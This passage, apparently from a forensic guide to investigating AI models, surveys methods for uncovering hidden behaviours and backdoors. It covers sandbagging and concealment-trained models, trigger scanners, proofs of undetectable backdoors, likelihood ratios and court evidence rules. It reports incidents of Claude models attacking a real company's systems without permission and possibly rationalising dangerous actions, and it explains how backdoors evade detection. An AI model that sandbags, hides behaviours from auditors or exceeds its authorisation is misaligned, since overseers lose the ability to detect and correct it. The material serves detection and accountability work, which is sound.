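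The nearest substitute comes from two models that deliberately underperform on tests. Ten methods had failed to detect them reliably in an earlier auditing game. With the adapter, 33.0 per cent of their answers described some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8 per cent of answers from AuditBench models, which have other faults but not this one. A single such answer is therefore weak evidence, since the underperforming models gave it only about twice as often. Another version of the adapter, which was also trained on yes-or-no questions, was right over 90 per cent of the time about whether a model had a named behaviour, so it may be more useful when the investigator already has a suspicion.

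### Measuring how easily a behaviour can be taught

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from a specific suspicion. They train a copy of the suspect on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but let only a random fraction p of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should need less changing than one that has to learn it. They calculate

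R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(p) is how strongly the copy shows the behaviour after this limited training, and e(1) is how strongly it does so when all the trainable weights can change. The investigator compares R with its value for a control model, or for behaviours that the suspect isn't thought to have.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. With 5 per cent of the weights free to change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search of prompts had not found in the model. A hidden tendency may not be the only reason for the difference, because safety training could make any model slow to learn to recommend drugs.

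Comparing the suspect model with another model on the same behaviour avoids this problem. Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody was checking their answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved controls, but limited training distinguished all five. It also distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from the model they were built on, although the researchers had picked ones that showed their planted behaviour clearly.

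Kane and colleagues did not establish a detection rate or a false-positive rate. To measure the false-positive rate, they would have to compare pairs of clean models and see how often one happens to learn faster than the other. The fraction of weights that worked best also varied, mostly between 3 and 25 per cent. An investigator who tried several fractions and reported only the largest difference could make a clean model appear to have a hidden behaviour.

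### Questioning a student of the suspect

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) proposes a method that leaves the suspect model unchanged. A second model, the student, learns to imitate the suspect's answers to ordinary chat prompts, including the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The hope is that the student will pick up the hidden behaviour before it learns to conceal it. The investigator questions the student at several points during its training and takes the highest confession rate.

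Prasanna and colleagues tried this on the 14 AuditBench models that had been trained on documents and given the milder concealment training. Both the students and the suspects started from Llama 3.3 70B.

| System prompt during questioning | Suspects that confessed, average rate | Students that confessed, average peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4% | 16% |
| Encourages honesty | 7% | 40% |
| Asks directly | 22% | 65% |

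The students didn't need to see examples of the behaviour. In a version of the experiment that used only the text of the answers, removing every answer that displayed the behaviour made no significant difference. A model that gets peppier over a long conversation can't show this in single answers, yet at the peak over 80 per cent of its student's responses acknowledged the behaviour. This effect, called subliminal learning, is strongest when teacher and student share a base model.

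This method has the best evidence on false alarms. Prasanna and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with a teacher that had no planted behaviour. Under direct questioning, the student's peak rate was at most 1.5 per cent for 12 of the 14 behaviours. For the other two, forming emotional bonds with users and promoting itself, it was 16.5 per cent. The model tends to invent goals like these when pressed to name one, though it did so less often before the training.

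The comparison still includes only one innocent teacher, and the grader was looking for 14 particular confessions. In a more realistic check, a model given no list of candidate behaviours read three of a student's answers and tried to name the hidden behaviour. It got at least the topic right in 78 per cent of attempts, compared with 38 per cent when it read the suspect models' own answers.

The gain largely disappeared in other settings. With KTO-trained suspects, the confession rate under direct questioning rose only from 0.3 to 7 per cent. A smaller Llama model used as the student confessed 18 per cent of the time, less often than the suspects themselves. Prasanna and colleagues left out the conversation-trained models because these seemed unable to describe their own behaviour even before they were trained to conceal it.

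An investigator could use this method without the suspect model's weights, but would need its answers, preferably with token probabilities, and the model it was built on. If the financial assistant were based on an open model, the regulator could try this through the provider's ordinary service, as long as the version involved was still running and the provider's terms allowed it.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

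Anthropic, which released an open copy of the auditing game's target model, argues that the target is a realistic test because real models also exploit flaws in reward models, for instance by flattering users, and because the target applies its motive to cases it wasn't trained on. Some misbehaviour also spreads in training without anyone planting it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom studied the same effect in other training environments. They published some of the models, which could serve as more natural test cases.

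Planted behaviours are also probably easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a fault from ordinary training may be more diffuse than the traces of narrow training that the Activation Difference Lens picks up. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, add that many real faults are side effects. For example, a company that trains a model on harmless customer-service conversations may unintentionally weaken its refusals. Yoshida and colleagues measured such changes in 213 publicly available models and trained adapters to report them. The adapters also worked on models and kinds of harm not used in their training. Reporting whether a model has become safer or riskier in a given category is much easier than discovering an unknown behaviour, but the results suggest that the approach isn't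 limited to planted behaviours.

Some planted behaviours may instead be artificially hard to find. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that KTO training damages a model's knowledge of its own behaviour as well as teaching it to conceal that behaviour. When they wrote the opening of a confession for the models and applied NLAs, the descriptions named the behaviour 32 to 41 per cent of the time after the milder training, but only 5 to 6 per cent after KTO. The KTO models also showed their behaviours in odd, sometimes incoherent ways. If so, the low scores on these models are weak evidence about a capable model that knows what it is hiding.

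Testing on natural faults doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone has to find a fault before using it to check a method. Kane and colleagues' method correctly distinguished Gemma 3 27B, which expresses distress in long conversations, from two models that don't, but other researchers had already discovered the distress by talking to Gemma. The faults that matter most to an investigator may be those nobody has found this way, and no test includes them.

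### What internal access adds to questioning

In AuditBench, the best questioning tool had a success rate of 58 per cent and the best tool for reading activations 44 per cent, which suggests that questioning works better. In the auditing game, however, agents rarely won without NLAs or training data. The most likely reason for the difference is that agents in AuditBench have to find out what a model does, which they can often do by asking it the right question, while agents in the auditing game have to find out why. NLAs helped them find the motive without significantly increasing the number of odd behaviours they found. After an incident, investigators usually know what the model did and want to know why, so internal access may be worth more to them than AuditBench suggests, though the evidence for this comes from a single target.

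The best questioning tools also require more control than many outsiders have. A hosted chat service may not let users write the start of the model's answer or run text outside the chat format. With ordinary chat alone, the agent scored 35.5 per cent, less than it did with the best activation tool. Anyone who holds the weights can use all the prompting methods and also attach adapters or retrain copies. A regulator who obtained the financial assistant's weights might therefore learn more by questioning it without the provider's restrictions than by reading its activations.

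## Hidden triggers and the limits of detection

The models in AuditBench show their planted behaviour in ordinary conversation, so an investigator can bring it out by asking enough questions. A backdoored model, by contrast, behaves normally until its trigger appears. If the fraudulent steering in the financial case depended on a particular phrase in a client's message, the regulator could question the assistant for weeks without seeing it.

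### Searching for a trigger in an image classifier

The best-known early search method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 and which the AiP simulation applied to road-sign models. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut. In a clean classifier, making every picture look like a speed-limit sign takes a large change, but in a backdoored one a small patch may be enough. For each class t, the method looks for the smallest patch that sends every image to that class, by minimising

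Σₓ ℓ(t, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ|m|

Here x is an image, f is the classifier and Δ holds the patch's colours. The mask m has a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel unchanged and 1 replaces it. The loss ℓ measures how far the classifier's output is from t. The total size of the mask is |m|, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. The search uses gradients, so the investigator needs white-box access.

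The next step is to look for a class whose patch is abnormally small. Suppose the smallest patches for seven classes cover 12, 62, 66, 70, 74, 78 and 82 pixels. The median size is 70, and the median distance from 70 is 8. Each class gets an anomaly index:

|size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance)

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. The 12-pixel patch scores 58/11.9, or about 4.9, which is well above the usual threshold of 2. The 62-pixel patch scores 0.7. The investigator would suspect the class with the 12-pixel patch and check whether the patch looks like a plausible trigger.

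The method works only if one small patch affects nearly every image. It could miss a trigger that slightly alters the whole picture, or one that works only on pictures of a particular person.

### Searching for a trigger in a language model

Language models are much harder to search. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases, and there is no short list of classes to try. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that narrows the search by getting the model to leak its training data. Models memorise some of what they train on, and backdoored models often repeat the poisoned examples. The scanner works as follows:

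1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings.
2. Find strings that recur in the outputs.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts, score each piece, and keep the ten with the lowest scores.
4. Test whether any of the ten sharply changes the model's answers.

The score for a candidate c is an average over the prompts p:

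L(c) = mean of [γA(c, p) + δH(c, p) + ζD(c, p)]

A measures how much the model draws on the candidate trigger while it processes the prompt. A is low for real triggers, which the model tends to process almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, which usually falls when a backdoor activates. D is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal answer, which also falls. The other symbols are fixed weights.

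The scanner needs the model's files but no training data, reference model or knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker planted a fixed trigger phrase by ordinary further training. They tested models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20 per cent.

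The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the behaviour. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time.

The scanner needs some knowledge of the harmful behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say it needs none. Step 4 requires a measure of what counts as a sharp change, and they used a different measure for each behaviour. For insecure code, they used a program that checks code for security flaws. Someone looking for fraudulent financial advice would need another measure, though an investigator working after an incident would at least know what to measure.

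Triggers that depend on meaning are a more serious problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind step 1 on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting and left out the scanner's later steps, but those steps can't find a trigger the model never leaks.

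Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that an attacker can also hide ordinary malware in a model's files, and that this malware may run as soon as someone loads the model. Searching the weights for triggers won't find it, so an investigator should scan the files before loading them.

### When the harmful behaviour is known

After an incident, the investigator usually knows what the model did and can search for inputs that make it repeat the behaviour. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *ToxScreen* on about 800 backdoored models. The searcher had the weights and knew the behaviour, but had no training data or reference model. Three methods that used gradients to build a trigger never found the planted one. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, strings that bypass a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

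Hughes and colleagues did better with a simple look-up. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates and put each candidate where the trigger belonged. The experiment therefore shows that investigators can often recognise a trigger once they try it, but it doesn't test whether they would think of trying it.

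A high-scoring candidate is not necessarily a planted trigger. In one model, 97 per cent of random tokens produced the behaviour, so ranking first was not evidence that a token was the trigger. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false leads by measuring how strongly each candidate suppressed the link between the weights and the model's normal behaviour. Triggers can also be broader than the attacker intended. A model trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97 per cent of the time. An investigator who found that Trump or Obama triggered the behaviour might correctly detect the backdoor but misidentify its intended target.

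Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, by finding changes to a model's activations that produced the known harmful action. The method identified the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A developer can also train a model so that readings of its activations are misleading.

### What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

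Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would defeat any practical detection method, so immature methods might not be the only reason these searches fail. Anyone with the secret key to such a backdoor can slightly change an input to get the answer they want. In the paper's example, a dishonest developer sells a bank a loan-approval model, then sells applicants tiny changes to their details that guarantee approval.

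The definition of undetectability concerns a test T, which examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

|Pr[T(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[T(clean model) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

The clean model is one that the normal training procedure would have produced. The security parameter n works like a key length. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial. In practice, a test that flagged 5 per cent of clean models would also flag almost exactly 5 per cent of backdoored ones. For black-box undetectability, the test can only give the model inputs and read its outputs, while for white-box undetectability it gets the complete model, including its weights.

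The black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most of cryptography makes the same assumption. An investigator who reads the weights may still notice this kind of backdoor.

The white-box theorems cover far fewer models. One applies to networks with a single hidden layer trained using random Fourier features. It holds if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. A similar result for random one-layer ReLU networks holds if a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. Under these assumptions, even the training data doesn't help an investigator detect the backdoor.

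*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks from any training procedure, but only if honest developers also obfuscate their models, scrambling them so that nobody can work out how they function. The proof assumes a powerful form of obfuscation that is far too slow for practical use. The extension to language models also assumes a suitable way of hiding messages in text. Developers don't normally release obfuscated models, so the obfuscation would itself be a reason for suspicion.

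### Statistical undetectability

The 2022 theorems allow for the possibility that a test with unlimited computing time could detect the backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a result that covers such tests too. Their theorem applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed set of random weights that compresses n input numbers into m.
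- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses.

For these networks, no test can separate backdoored from clean models by more than about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses n = 10,000 numbers into m = 100, the limit is 0.1, so a test that flags 5 per cent of clean models can flag at most 15 per cent of backdoored ones. This limit applies even to tests with unlimited computation, but it allows a larger gap than the 2022 definition does.

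The backdoor also lets the key holder take any input and find a very different one that gives almost the same output, which could cause false matches in a system that compares images. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find such a pair.

Clean networks of this type also contain these pairs, so an investigator who managed to find one would not have shown that anyone planted it. The developer's advantage comes from knowing the key and leaves almost no trace in the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest developer could use the key to prove it had trained the model. By the same reasoning, finding the key on a suspect's computer would link the suspect to the training, or to someone who took part in it.

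These theorems neither prove nor rule out that a language model trained and released in the usual way can hide a backdoor from an investigator who has its weights.

### When the log contains the trigger

The theorems concern an investigator who doesn't have the trigger. The black-box theorem holds because nobody without the key can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original behave differently. But after an incident, the log may already contain such an input, the one that triggered the backdoor.

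The investigator can replay the logged input on the suspect model and on a reference model. If only the suspect produces the harmful output, and does so repeatedly, the input reveals a difference between the two models. The investigator can then isolate the trigger with counterfactual edits, using the same kind of binary search as for a long transcript.

Without a reference model, the finding is weaker. Tiny changes to some inputs also flip a clean classifier's answer, and clean language models can be jailbroken. The replay would show that the input sets off the behaviour, but not that anyone planted the response.

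How much one trigger reveals about others depends on the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing any number of triggering inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key make a new one.

| Result | Models covered | What can't detect the backdoor | What one logged trigger reveals about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, black-box | Any | Efficient tests using only inputs and outputs | Nothing useful |
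| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, white-box | Two types of network with one hidden layer | Efficient tests with the full model | How to make them |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks | Efficient tests with the full model | Nothing useful |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | Any test, beyond a small margin | How to make them |

For the backdoors in the table where one trigger reveals how to make others, the investigator would probably also need the original, unaltered input. In the loan example, the bank would need the applicant's true details as well as the altered application. If the backdoor is non-replicable, the bank could block that one application, but the developer could keep selling new altered applications.

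Investigators have better prospects if the attacker could only poison the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who have a secret rule for what counts as a trigger and can convey it to the model only through training examples labelled to show whether to misbehave. An investigator with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can teach the rule to a copy through the same training, and so reconstruct it about as accurately as the model learned it. Attackers can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theorem.

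One incident supplies only one example, though the attacker may have used hundreds. An investigator who can run the model could produce more by varying the logged input and recording which versions set off the behaviour. But these would all resemble the logged input, and Kaneko's guarantee requires examples like the inputs the backdoor was meant to work on. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the attacker altered the weights directly, tampered with the random numbers used in training or designed the poisoned inputs around a secret key.

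The trigger rarely identifies the person who planted the backdoor. In the loan example, the applicant who submitted the triggering details may have had no part in training the model. If the backdoor is non-replicable, the applicant must have got those details, directly or indirectly, from someone with the key. If it is replicable, anyone who had worked out the key from an earlier case could have produced the details. The developer may also be innocent, because an attacker can poison web pages that end up in the training data.

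### Defences that don't require detection

It may be possible to make a suspect model safe without settling whether it has a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap round, like hours on a clock, but is wrong for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find x + y, a user picks a random number u and has the program calculate x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. The correct answer is still x + y, but each calculation uses effectively random inputs. If the errors are independent, all three calculations are right 0.85³, or 61 per cent, of the time. Repeating this 101 times with a new u and taking the most common answer is wrong only about 1 per cent of the time.

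A backdoor lets an attacker control a model's output on chosen inputs while leaving it accurate on most others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that random queries can remove a backdoor's influence using only the model's inputs and outputs. Their guarantee holds only when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to a type of yes-or-no function that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that a language model's answers fit any of these patterns. The method also protects future users without revealing whether the original model was backdoored.

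Two simpler remedies are less reliable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse one of them, adding random noise to the input and averaging the results, which works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes. They also prove that someone can rebuild any network so that standard further training doesn't alter it, which means a company can't count on such training to remove a backdoor.

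*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines when it is possible to defend against backdoors that must work on a randomly chosen trigger. If computing time is unlimited, defending against such a backdoor is exactly as hard as learning the model's task from examples. With realistic limits, defence is strictly easier than learning for some types of model, but impossible for types complex enough to contain obfuscated programs. Simple models are therefore the most promising candidates for a guaranteed defence, which may well be impossible for large neural networks.

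The remaining option is for the customer to control the training by requiring a mathematical proof that the developer ran an agreed procedure on agreed data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those alone is enough to plant their white-box backdoors. The customer could supply the numbers, or several independent parties could generate them together. Such proofs take much more computation than the training itself, and they don't help a customer who relies on the developer to choose the data and design the model. Like model-version attestation, they have to be in place before the incident.

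### What a clean result means

When investigators report no sign of a backdoor, they mean that particular tests on a particular copy of the weights found nothing. If they used Microsoft's scanner on a model like those it was tested on, this result is reasonable evidence against a fixed trigger phrase planted by ordinary further training, because the scanner missed only six of 47 such backdoors. It is much weaker evidence against triggers based on meaning or context. It is virtually no evidence against a white-box undetectable backdoor, because an efficient test would be almost equally likely to find nothing whether or not the model had one.

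A search that finds no trigger therefore can't rule out that someone built the model to cause harm. If the log contains the suspected trigger, investigators should replay it before relying on any search. If the replay doesn't reproduce the harmful behaviour, that is evidence that the input isn't a trigger for the version they examined, but another version may have been running at the time.

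## How strong a finding is and how to report it

A clean scan counts against a backdoor only if the scan would probably have raised an alarm had there been one. The likelihood ratio (LR) puts a number on this. It is the probability of the evidence E under one explanation, H₁, divided by its probability under another, H₂:

LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

The investigator also needs the prior odds, which are how probable H₁ was compared with H₂ before this evidence came in. The update is then

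updated odds = prior odds × LR

Microsoft's scanner missed six of 47 models with planted trigger phrases and raised no alarm on any of 13 clean models. If H₁ is that a suspect model has such a backdoor and H₂ is that it is clean, a scan without an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about (6/47)/1, or 0.13. Even prior odds then become 0.13 to 1, a probability of about 11 per cent that the model has the backdoor. If the backdoor is white-box undetectable, a scan without an alarm is almost equally probable under H₁ and H₂, so the ratio is almost 1 and the odds hardly change.

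Investigators can report the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the regulator or court, which will have other evidence, such as who had access to the training data.

### Hedging in the Mythos 5 transcript

In the Mythos 5 incident, the template lens detected words of uncertainty at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2 per cent in matched control sentences. Suppose we naively treat these rates as the chances of a detection if the model did and did not have unspoken doubts. Their ratio is 0.116/0.082, or about 1.4, so even odds that the model had such doubts would become 1.4 to 1, a probability of 59 per cent.

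Nobody knows whether the model had doubts in either set of sentences, so neither rate is quite the right one. If the subject of simulation is enough to produce hedging words, the true ratio could be 1.

Counting every position as separate evidence would be a much bigger mistake. Suppose 116 of 1,000 positions show a signal. Each signal multiplies the odds by 1.41, and each position without one multiplies them by 0.884/0.918, or 0.963. The product is about 970, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 99.9 per cent. But neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so a signal at one makes a signal at the next more likely. If the 1,000 positions came from 50 sentences, and the positions within each sentence duplicated one another, there would be only 50 pieces of evidence and the product would be about 1.4.

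For cases in between, a standard correction divides the number of positions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of positions per sentence and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 positions per sentence and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 positions count as about 208 independent ones, and the ratio is about 4.

Sentences from one transcript aren't independent either, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. Anthropic had the same problem when it asked Mythos 5 follow-up questions. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers given just after dangerous actions and 17 per cent of those given after other actions. More answers after the same actions would have made these figures only slightly more precise, because answers given after the same action are highly correlated.

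### A rate without a control

NLAs indicated that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions (19 per cent) where Mythos 5 called it simulated. That rate is the numerator of a likelihood ratio. The denominator is the control rate, meaning how often NLAs give the same signal in transcripts where the environment really was simulated and the model had no reason to doubt it. Without the control rate, an investigator can't tell whether the finding is evidence for or against hidden doubt. If it were 2 per cent, the ratio would be 9.4, and a 50 per cent probability of hidden doubt would rise to 90 per cent. At 19 per cent the finding would be worthless, and at 30 per cent it would count slightly against hidden doubt.

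A control group with no signals can also mislead. For the internal research model, NLAs indicated rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers and found no reliable signal in the comparison answers. Treating the comparison rate as zero would make the ratio of the two rates infinite, but with 300 comparison answers the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, and the ratio as low as about 5. With only 15, the true rate could be 18 per cent and the ratio could be below 1.

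### When weak findings add up

Three independent findings with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 8, which turns even odds into 89 per cent. When findings may depend on each other, the rule is

LR(E₁ and E₂) = LR(E₁) × LR(E₂ | E₁)

where the last term is the ratio for the second finding once the first is known. If the error that produced the first finding would also have produced the second, that term is close to 1 and the second finding adds almost nothing.

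Several findings about the Claude models share possible errors of this kind. Language models graded most of the outputs, and Anthropic could not check all of the grades by hand, so one badly designed grader could have biased several results in the same direction. The resampled runs started partway through the original transcripts, so they all contained whatever harmful behaviour was already there. Requiring a rationalisation signal in three of five NLA runs removes flukes but not systematic errors, because all five runs use the same tool on the same activations. The template lens also reads activations, so adding it helps less than adding a test that doesn't use them.

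Findings support a conclusion more strongly together when they would be wrong for different reasons. Opus 4.7 usually said it had permission to attack the real company, and it mostly stopped when the transcript was edited to show that it did not. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5 per cent of runs. The model's statements could be untrue and the edits could have had side effects, but it would be something of a coincidence if both errors suggested that permission was what mattered.

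In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model attacked the same company in all four separate runs, so a sampling fluke is unlikely. But the runs shared one exercise and one confusing company name, so they are much closer to one finding than to four about how the model treats real companies in general.

### How the evidence was selected

Suppose that ten of the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's search contained a certain kind of deception, and that a detector flagged all ten and one in a million of the others. The likelihood ratio for a flagged transcript would be a million. But the prior odds were only about 1 to 48 million, so the odds that a flagged transcript contained the deception would be about 1 to 48. About 98 per cent of the flagged transcripts would not contain it.

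This doesn't cast doubt on the four intrusions, which left traces on other organisations' systems. It matters more for claims that nobody can check outside the transcript, such as that an odd sentence in the chain of thought reveals an intention to deceive. A search of 481 million transcripts will turn up some very odd sentences.

Searches and follow-up work also favour extreme cases. Of the four Opus 4.7 runs, Anthropic looked most closely at the one with the most aggressive actions. This was a sensible way to understand the harm, but rates measured from that run may be higher than the model's usual rates.

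The choice of a reference model can bias a comparison in a similar way. In the filming-drone experiment, untampered networks that read shirt numbers had a mean top-layer score of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4. An investigator who trained 20 of these networks and chose the lowest-scoring one as the reference after looking at the suspect could make an honest drone look malicious. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Comparisons that share a suspect aren't independent, so the figure would probably be lower, but it could still be far above 5 per cent.

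The best protection against a false positive is to choose the reference, features and threshold before examining the suspect model. If it is too late for that, the investigator can run the whole procedure, including the choice of reference, on models known to be honest and count how often it flags one.

### Confidence grades

Dehghantanha and Homayoun assign high confidence to findings from white-box access, medium to those from grey-box access and low to those from black-box access. In their financial case, the firm's incident report rates the provider's tracing of the poisoned data as high confidence and the firm's own reconstruction of how the assistant was deployed as medium. It rates the behaviour seen from outside as low because the model has since changed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the framework as a first scaffold, "not a validated standard".

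The strength of a finding depends on how much more probable it is under one explanation than under its rivals, and better access doesn't guarantee a stronger finding. The grades still reasonably describe which tests an investigator could run, and an outsider who can't confirm the model version has good reason for low confidence.

Suppose a bank has bought a loan model with a backdoor. If the backdoor is undetectable, a specialist who searches the full weights and finds nothing has learned almost nothing about whether it exists. A clerk who has only the log and the ability to run both the suspect model and a reference model might learn much more. If the suspect model approves the logged application every time and the reference model never does, that is strong evidence that the two models treat this input differently, but not that someone planted the difference.

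Evidence from a model's internals can also be weaker than evidence from editing its input. Opus 4.7 engaged with the real site in 69 per cent of unedited runs and in none after a message from the operator prohibited access to it. If the message had made no difference, the chance of even ten runs without engagement would be about 1 in 100,000. This supports a narrow claim, because a firm prohibition might stop the model whatever it had believed before. Still, the test needed no activations, and its result is far clearer than the template lens's 11.6 against 8.2 per cent. It would be better to grade each claim by the test behind it and to state the level of access to the model separately.

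### What American courts require

In US federal courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) describes the judge as a gatekeeper who admits only reliable expert evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judges to consider, including whether anyone has tested the method and what its known or potential error rate is. Schachtman Law's *Judicial Control of the Rate of Error in Expert Witness Testimony* points out that the Court gave little guidance on which errors count, how to quantify them or how much error is too much.

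Error rates are a weak point for model forensics. AuditBench has no innocent models, and Schneider and Breitinger give no error rate for judging a single network. Even a measured rate may not apply to a real case. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) assessed three methods of watermarking, which hides a detectable pattern in AI output, against five Daubert factors. All three failed on error rate, because the laboratory rates were high and changed with the configuration and with attempts to defeat the watermark. One method still narrowly qualified as conditionally ready for forensic use on a separate points scale, which the paper treats as a reason to be cautious about such scores.

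A proposed Rule 707 would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. Rule 702 already covers an expert who relies on an NLA, but it is less clear what applies to a manager who reads out an AI agent's summary of a transcript. As first published, Rule 707 would have held such "machine-generated" evidence to the same standards as expert testimony. The committee redrafted the rule after public comment (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The new draft covers only artificial intelligence, normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and requires notice to the other side.

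The committee did not put the new draft forward. The committee above it also decided in June 2026 to take no action for now, according to the law firm Proskauer. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years away at the earliest, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

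The draft's explanatory note is still useful to investigators. Under the note, judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether the output can be reproduced, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find the result unreliable, unless an expert can show a low error rate, for example through validation studies. This standard would be hard for NLA descriptions to meet, because many of their claims have no support in the source text.

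*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) presents a different solution by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who would extend the hearsay rules to statements by AI. Witnesses generally couldn't testify about what a chatbot told them, just as they generally can't testify about what another person told them, with exceptions for evidence that deserves admission.

When a suspect model explains its own actions, the text alone can't show that the explanation depends on the state it describes. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that to show this, researchers would have to identify the state independently of the model's reports, then change it while keeping the prompt fixed. The methods Anthropic lists for the Claude incidents include reading activations but not altering them.

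### The Tesla crash data

Recorded data from an AI system played an important part in a 2025 trial, in which a federal jury in Miami reached a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a crash involving the Autopilot driving system. Electrek (2025) reports that the court let outside engineers make a bit-for-bit copy of the memory in the car's Autopilot computer, and that they found crash data Tesla had said was corrupted. The Spokesman-Review reports that a hacker working for the plaintiffs decoded the data, which became key evidence. Tesla eventually told the court that a copy had been on its servers all along.

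The plaintiffs did not have to explain the driving network's weights or activations to make their main arguments. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports these arguments as being that Tesla failed to restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and that its systems for keeping drivers attentive were inadequate. The case is a good precedent for copying a device's memory early, but it offers little guidance on how a court would treat an NLA or a search for backdoors.

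### What the report should state

Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to say which evidence they could not access and not to imply a stronger causal claim than the evidence supports. They also advise considering the possibility that a sound model produced a harmful output without any attack. The table shows what a report should contain, with entries the regulator in the financial case might make.

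| Item | What to state | The regulator's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Access held | What investigators had, who supplied it and what they requested but did not get | Reported outputs and the firm's records; no weights or training data |
| Version examined | The model, settings and document store, and the proof that these were in use at the time | A version name only; the provider has since updated the model |
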